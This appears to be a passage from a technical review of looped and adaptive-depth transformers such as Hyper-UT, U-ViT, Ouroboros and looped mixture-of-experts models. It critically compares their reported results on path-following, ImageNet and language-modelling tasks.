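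Abnar and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language improves generalization on this task, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because they report no results for a T5 trained from scratch on the same data. The models in the main experiment can't serve as that comparison because they had a different architecture, and their sequences were more than three times as long and contained larger numbers.

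### Learned stopping beyond the training range

Fair allocation helps on harder problems only if the model also runs for long enough. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested this using a Universal Transformer with ACT. The task was to decide whether a directed path connects two nodes of a graph, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After training on one to five hops, the model was still 96% to 99.6% accurate at six hops but scored exactly 50% from eight hops onward.

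Its learned number of steps hardly grew at the two nodes in question, from about 3 for one hop to about 4.5 for eight to twelve hops. Chen's own repeated-layer model, which takes its number of steps as a setting, solved eight-hop problems perfectly when it had at least eight steps, but its accuracy collapsed at ten hops. Wider versions reached ten hops, which is consistent with the gain Abnar and colleagues saw from widening UT.

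The step counts need careful interpretation because a node that has stopped can still pass on information through nodes that are running, and the ACT model solved six-hop problems with only about 4.3 steps. Chen's model also has a gate that helps it preserve earlier results, but the gate accounts for only part of its advantage over the ACT model. Beyond the training range, Chen's model averaged 75% accuracy with the gate and 71% without it, while the ACT model averaged 62%. On nested logic, the ACT model took about 10 steps, roughly what the problems required, and scored 91%, compared with 95% for Chen's model.

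Early stopping is also more damaging on the graph task than on C-PVR. Chen allowed each node to attend only to its neighbours, so information moves at most one hop per step. In C-PVR any position can attend to any other, and a model that doubles its jumps could solve nine hops in a few repetitions, so a slow rise in depth would matter less. The Apple group does not report a direct test of early stopping, which would force UT and Hyper-UT to continue past their usual stopping points on nine-hop examples. If accuracy rose, the stopping rule would be the cause of the errors, and if not, the repeated layer itself would be.

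Others have found that extra repetitions help up to a point. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, models trained on up to 12 hops did poorly on longer chains when they ran for the same number of repetitions as in training. With more repetitions at test time, the best model reached 19 hops, but too many repetitions made the predictions worse. These models recall facts stored in their weights, whereas C-PVR supplies all the facts in the input. They were also trained on longer chains only after they had learned shorter ones. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a limit. On graph problems, extra loops can help a trained looped block only within a finite range, and the hardest graph the block is guaranteed to solve depends on the difficulty and depth of its training.

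The results of Moosa and colleagues fit the Apple group's argument least well. Their models learned to use more repetitions on harder problems without any difficulty labels, but accuracy dropped sharply at problem sizes missing from the training data. On arithmetic expressions longer than those in training, neither sharing weights nor adaptive depth helped much, although deciding after each repetition whether to continue gave a modest benefit. Longer expressions are also longer inputs, so input length may partly explain these failures, a problem C-PVR avoids by keeping the length fixed.

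Their closest task to C-PVR asks for the node K steps ahead on a cycle. Depth rose with K, but K appears in the question, and they report no test with K above the training maximum of four. They also found that a model can match depth to difficulty by using surface cues. A version that chose its depth in advance relied mostly on how many other nodes depended on the current one, while a version that decided after each repetition followed the progress of the search. In C-PVR, the first number gives a rough hint of the path's length, so a model could allocate depth reasonably well there by using that hint or by following its progress along the path.

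A learned stopping rule also changes what the repeated layer learns. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated this effect from the rule's choice of when to stop. They trained some models without a stopping rule, using fixed weights for the errors at each depth, and then stopped them once their predictions were confident enough. On modular arithmetic, this often matched or beat rules learned during training. They also froze models that had been trained with a rule and fitted new rules to them. The weakness of these models appeared to come mainly from their intermediate results, not from the rule. The learned rules in this study weight the errors at each step, whereas ACT blends the vectors, and the arithmetic problems stayed within the training range. Still, a shared model with a simple confidence rule would have been a useful comparison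 for UT.

ACT's starting settings can matter as much as its design. With the usual setting, which gives a token about a 50% chance of stopping at each step, nine of Sapunov's 13 Sudoku runs got stuck stopping too early. Starting with a stopping probability of about 5% made training reliable for models with 8 to 32 memory tokens. Abnar and colleagues do not report their starting value, but if UT had the same problem, it should have used very few layers, and it used more than Hyper-UT did. Like C-PVR's sequences, Sapunov's puzzles have a fixed size, but they have no hop count, so they test reliability more than complexity generalization. Even so, one model trained with a limit of 18 steps improved from 52% at its last trained step to 66% when he ran it for 36 steps.

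## Image classification and later ways to add capacity to repeated layers

In C-PVR, every answer depends on a chain of steps. To test whether Hyper-UT also helps on a task with no explicit chain, Abnar and colleagues chose ImageNet-1k, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They call this a "System-1" problem, a term from psychology for quick, intuitive judgement. Earlier researchers had found that models with adaptive depth saved computation on ImageNet but were less accurate than ordinary ones, which the Apple group attributed to the small capacity of a single shared layer.

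### Two layers instead of twelve

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors as a language model does tokens. An extra vector, the class token, gathers the information used to classify the image. ViT B/16 is the base size, with 12 layers, vectors of 768 entries and patches of 16 × 16 pixels. U-ViT replaces the 12 layers with one shared layer and ACT, and Hyper U-ViT adds the hyper-module. U-ViT L/16 is a wider version, with vectors of 1,024 entries. The first two number columns below give the group's own figures for the average image, in billions of operations (GFLOPs), and the last two are calculated from them.

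| Model | Average layers | GFLOPs | GFLOPs per layer | Saving against ViT B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B/16 | 12 | 17.76 | 1.48 | – |
| U-ViT B/16 | 7 | 10.51 | 1.50 | 41% |
| U-ViT L/16 | 6 | 15.89 | 2.65 | 11% |
| Hyper U-ViT B/16 | 2 | 3.45 | 1.73 | 81% |

The 81% saving is above the "over 70%" in the abstract. All of it comes from running fewer layers, since each repetition of Hyper U-ViT uses about 17% more compute than a ViT layer. The average depth of 2 could be rounded from anything between 1.5 and 2.5, so the true overhead per repetition could be anywhere from negligible to 55%.

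Abnar and colleagues report accuracy only as a bar chart, for the original ImageNet validation images and for ImageNet v2, a newer set of test photographs. Hyper U-ViT matched ViT B/16, while U-ViT fell short of it. Widening U-ViT helped less, and less reliably, than adding the hyper-module. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k are sensitive to data augmentation, but Abnar and colleagues list none alongside their optimizer settings. Without printed accuracies, it is hard to tell how strong the ViT B/16 baseline was.

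The table also omits parameter counts, which matter for a claim about capacity. A ViT B/16 layer has about 7.1 million weights, so its 12 layers have 85 million, while U-ViT B/16 repeats one layer and has only 7.1 million. Hyper U-ViT generates the 6.5 million weights of the MLP and attention's input projections, and its generators need that many parameters for each entry in the module embeddings. It would store as many layer weights as ViT B/16 with 13-entry embeddings, and about 416 million, nearly five times as many, with 64-entry embeddings. Hyper U-ViT may therefore have matched ViT with a fifth of the computation but considerably more memory.

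Abnar and colleagues also do not report running times. They calculated GFLOPs from the average number of layers, which assumes that a token needs no computation after it stops. Real hardware saves that work only if the software removes stopped tokens from the calculation. If the hyper-module generates one set of weights per image, it has to keep doing so until the last token stops, so the computation it needs depends on the maximum depth rather than the average.

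As on C-PVR, a few tokens can run much longer than the rest and barely raise the average. If all 196 patches of a 224 × 224 image stopped after two repetitions and the class token stopped after 12, the average would still be 2.05.

Still, an average of two suggests that ImageNet needs little sequential depth. A small experiment in *Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) suggests the same for CIFAR-10, an easier image-classification benchmark. A model with two reusable layers reached 91.4% accuracy after eight steps and only 91.7% when trained with 16.

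I would therefore read the ImageNet result as evidence about capacity.

 

The photographs have no hop count, and the test images are no harder than the training images, so the experiment doesn't test complexity generalization. An ordinary ViT B/16 cut to two layers would need about 3.0 GFLOPs, less than Hyper U-ViT, but would probably be much less accurate. Training one, along with a Hyper U-ViT fixed at two repetitions, would separate the effect of the generated weights from that of the stopping rule.

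### What a repetition is worth

U-ViT's lower accuracy fits the view that one shared layer has too little capacity. For language models, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* measures how much capacity sharing gives up. The study fits 116 training runs, with and without loops, to a single formula:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the prediction error on held-out text, and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of repetitions. The other letters are fitted constants. Running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks if φ were 1, and the extra runs would add nothing if φ were 0.

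The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, two passes through a block are equivalent to about 1.4 separate blocks, four passes to 1.9 and eight to 2.6, while the computation doubles each time. In the study's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

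The exponent rose to 0.65 with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of intermediate results from one loop to the next and mix them. Four passes were then worth about 2.4 blocks. This gain came from better communication between loops, without separate weights for each loop, so a shortage of stored weights is only part of the problem. The exponent fell to 0.38 when training sent its error signal back through only the later loops, even though this lowered prediction error at a given training budget. The study did not test generated weights.

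It also measures something different from C-PVR. On mathematics problems and simple reasoning tasks, the looped and ordinary models showed no consistent difference at these training budgets. Repeating a layer can be a poor substitute for adding a new one when predicting text, but still be necessary for following a longer chain.

### Generating corrections to a shared layer

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Ouroboros*, generate weight changes at each repetition, much as the hyper-module does. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They kept the first eight layers, the last eight and one from the middle, discarded the other 19, and repeated the middle layer. A small network called the Controller takes the average of all the token vectors and the step number, and adjusts each weight matrix W in the repeated layer:

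W(t) = W + c B diag(δ(t)) A

Here c is a constant, and B and A are thin, frozen matrices that capture how the discarded layers differed, on average, from the one that stayed. The Controller supplies only δ(t), a list of 32 numbers that sets how strongly each of 32 fixed directions contributes. As in the hyper-module, the result mixes fixed matrices in changing proportions. But each matrix in the mixture is very simple and the full matrix W always remains, so the Controller needs only 0.7 million parameters.

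For comparison, Jaber and Jaber trained a version with a fixed δ for each step, whatever the input. Lower loss is better:

| Repetitions | Controller | Fixed changes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.082 | 6.519 |
| 4 | 5.075 | 5.246 |
| 8 | 5.080 | 5.119 |

The Controller had a lower loss at every depth, but its advantage was large only at one repetition, when the layer runs just once. By eight repetitions the difference was 0.04. The Controller's loss hardly changed with depth, even at 16 repetitions, so it gained almost nothing from running the layer again.

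On 12 passages of new text, the Controller model had a loss of 5.961, worse than the 5.690 of the same 17 layers with no Controller and no further training. It did better on only three passages. Jaber and Jaber attribute this to the frozen final layers, which could not adapt to the changed vectors they received. That is plausible, but they did not test it by unfreezing those layers. More varied training data and other restrictions narrowed the gap only slightly. They report no held-out result for the fixed changes, so the experiment does not show whether input-dependent weights are better than fixed changes on new text.

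Their comparison table presents Ouroboros as the only system whose weight changes depend on the current hidden state. The table omits Hyper-UT, which did this in 2023. It also lists RingFormer, a 2025 system, as using fixed signals, but *Tying the Loop* describes those signals as input-dependent.

### Choosing experts on every loop

Looped mixture-of-experts models add capacity by having a router select experts for each token again on every loop. A token can therefore pass through different experts each time, although the model stores the block only once.

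Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, found that a token reaches 16 different experts without looping and 36 with eight passes. Their settings imply a block of eight layers, where each layer's router picks two of eight experts on each pass. Independent random choices would have reached about 58 of the 64 experts, so the routers repeated many earlier choices.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, call this problem "expert selection collapse". When all loops shared a router, the model used the experts in nearly the same pattern on every loop. They gave each loop its own router and kept the experts shared, which adds few parameters. In a model with nine loops, going back to a shared router raised perplexity from 18.62 to 19.83 partway through training. Removing either of two measures that stabilize the repeated computation raised it more, to about 25 or 26.

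At equal computation, their full design had lower perplexity when it looped its layers. A model with 700 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.36 when it ran its ten layers once with 26 experts per token, and 16.58 when it ran them four times with five experts per token. Average accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. These results are compatible with the exponent of 0.46 because models with more loops had fewer parameters in that study, whereas He and colleagues kept all the parameters and used fewer of them on each pass. Their looped models also had extra connections between loops, which may explain some of the gain.

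*Tying the Loop* confirms the collapse but casts doubt on the remedy. In a token-by-token comparison of models with 32 experts per layer, repeated layers with a shared router chose the same top expert in 73% to 83% of cases, compared with 3% by chance. Separate routers reduced this agreement to between 13% and 19%, but the loss changed by at most 0.009 and did not always improve. He and colleagues' gain was about 0.06 on the same scale. The two designs differ in many ways, and either effect could depend on other details of the model or its training.

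Separate attention weights for each repetition helped more consistently, lowering the loss by 0.030 to 0.058. Wang and colleagues found the same when the repetitions shared routers. In their most heavily looped model, which runs a single layer of 64 experts 16 times, separate attention lowered the loss by 0.049 after 100 billion training tokens. But separate attention added about 63 million parameters to the model's 491 million, so some of the gain may come from size alone.

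These findings suggest two checks on Hyper-UT. The first is to see whether its router also settles on nearly the same mixture at every repetition, since Abnar and colleagues publish no routing scores that would rule this out. The second is to generate only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, rather than both together. This would show whether attention matters most in Hyper-UT too, and could make the generator much smaller.

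A simpler option is not to share the first and last layers. In *Tying the Loop*, giving the model two separate layers at each end lowered the loss by about 0.1, more than any other single change, though it nearly doubled the number of parameters. Hyper-UT, by contrast, uses the same hyper-modules in every repetition.

### A random choice of layers

Mohamud and Ravanelli's model has a pool of L ordinary layers and, instead of using a router, picks one at random at each of T steps, during both training and inference. With two layers and 16 steps, there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible sequences, and the layers have to work in any order.

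On CIFAR-10, the two-layer model came within about one percentage point of the 92.5% accuracy of an ordinary eight-layer ViT, with about a quarter of the parameters. Combining 16 random runs per image closed the gap but took 16 times the computation. On a set of hard mazes, a model trained with 16 steps solved 82.9%, and it solved 87.1% when run for 24 steps without retraining. The best comparison model, which repeats its layers in a fixed order, solved 85.3%.

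If random selection works this well, an improvement from adding a pool of layers or modules does not show that the router has learned to choose the right one for each input. A Hyper-UT with random mixing proportions would therefore be a useful control, alongside the fixed mixture suggested earlier.

### Abnar's later work on parameters and computation

Abnar has since studied capacity and computation in language models without repeated layers. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of parameters and the computation per example as two separate sources of capacity. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Josh Susskind and Vimal Thilak, who co-wrote the Hyper-UT paper with Abnar, also worked on it.

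The group trained mixture-of-experts models and varied their sparsity S, the share of experts that a token does not use. They propose this formula for the training loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The third term covers the effect of using only some of the experts, and the fourth lets that effect depend on the model's size. For a fixed amount of training compute, as sparsity rose, the best models had more total parameters, used fewer of them per token and reached a lower loss. Each token then took less compute, so the models could train on more text. When the total size was fixed, there was a best level of sparsity, which was higher for larger models. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same form of equation with a different definition of sparsity. Its own runs also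 showed more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower loss as sparsity rose.

However, extra parameters did not fully replace computation. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect the sparser models did too little computation per example, though they say this needs further analysis. Writing out intermediate steps helped the sparse models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which fits that explanation. The researchers mention Universal Transformers as another way to vary computation separately from parameters, but their experiments do not include any.

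*From Dense to Dynamic*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kumari Nishu and colleagues, including Abnar, describes another way to spend more computation on harder inputs. The method converts an existing language model into a mixture of experts of different sizes, using 5 billion tokens of further training. A router predicts how difficult each token is and sends harder tokens to larger experts. These tokens get more computation within a layer but, unlike in Hyper-UT, no additional sequential steps.
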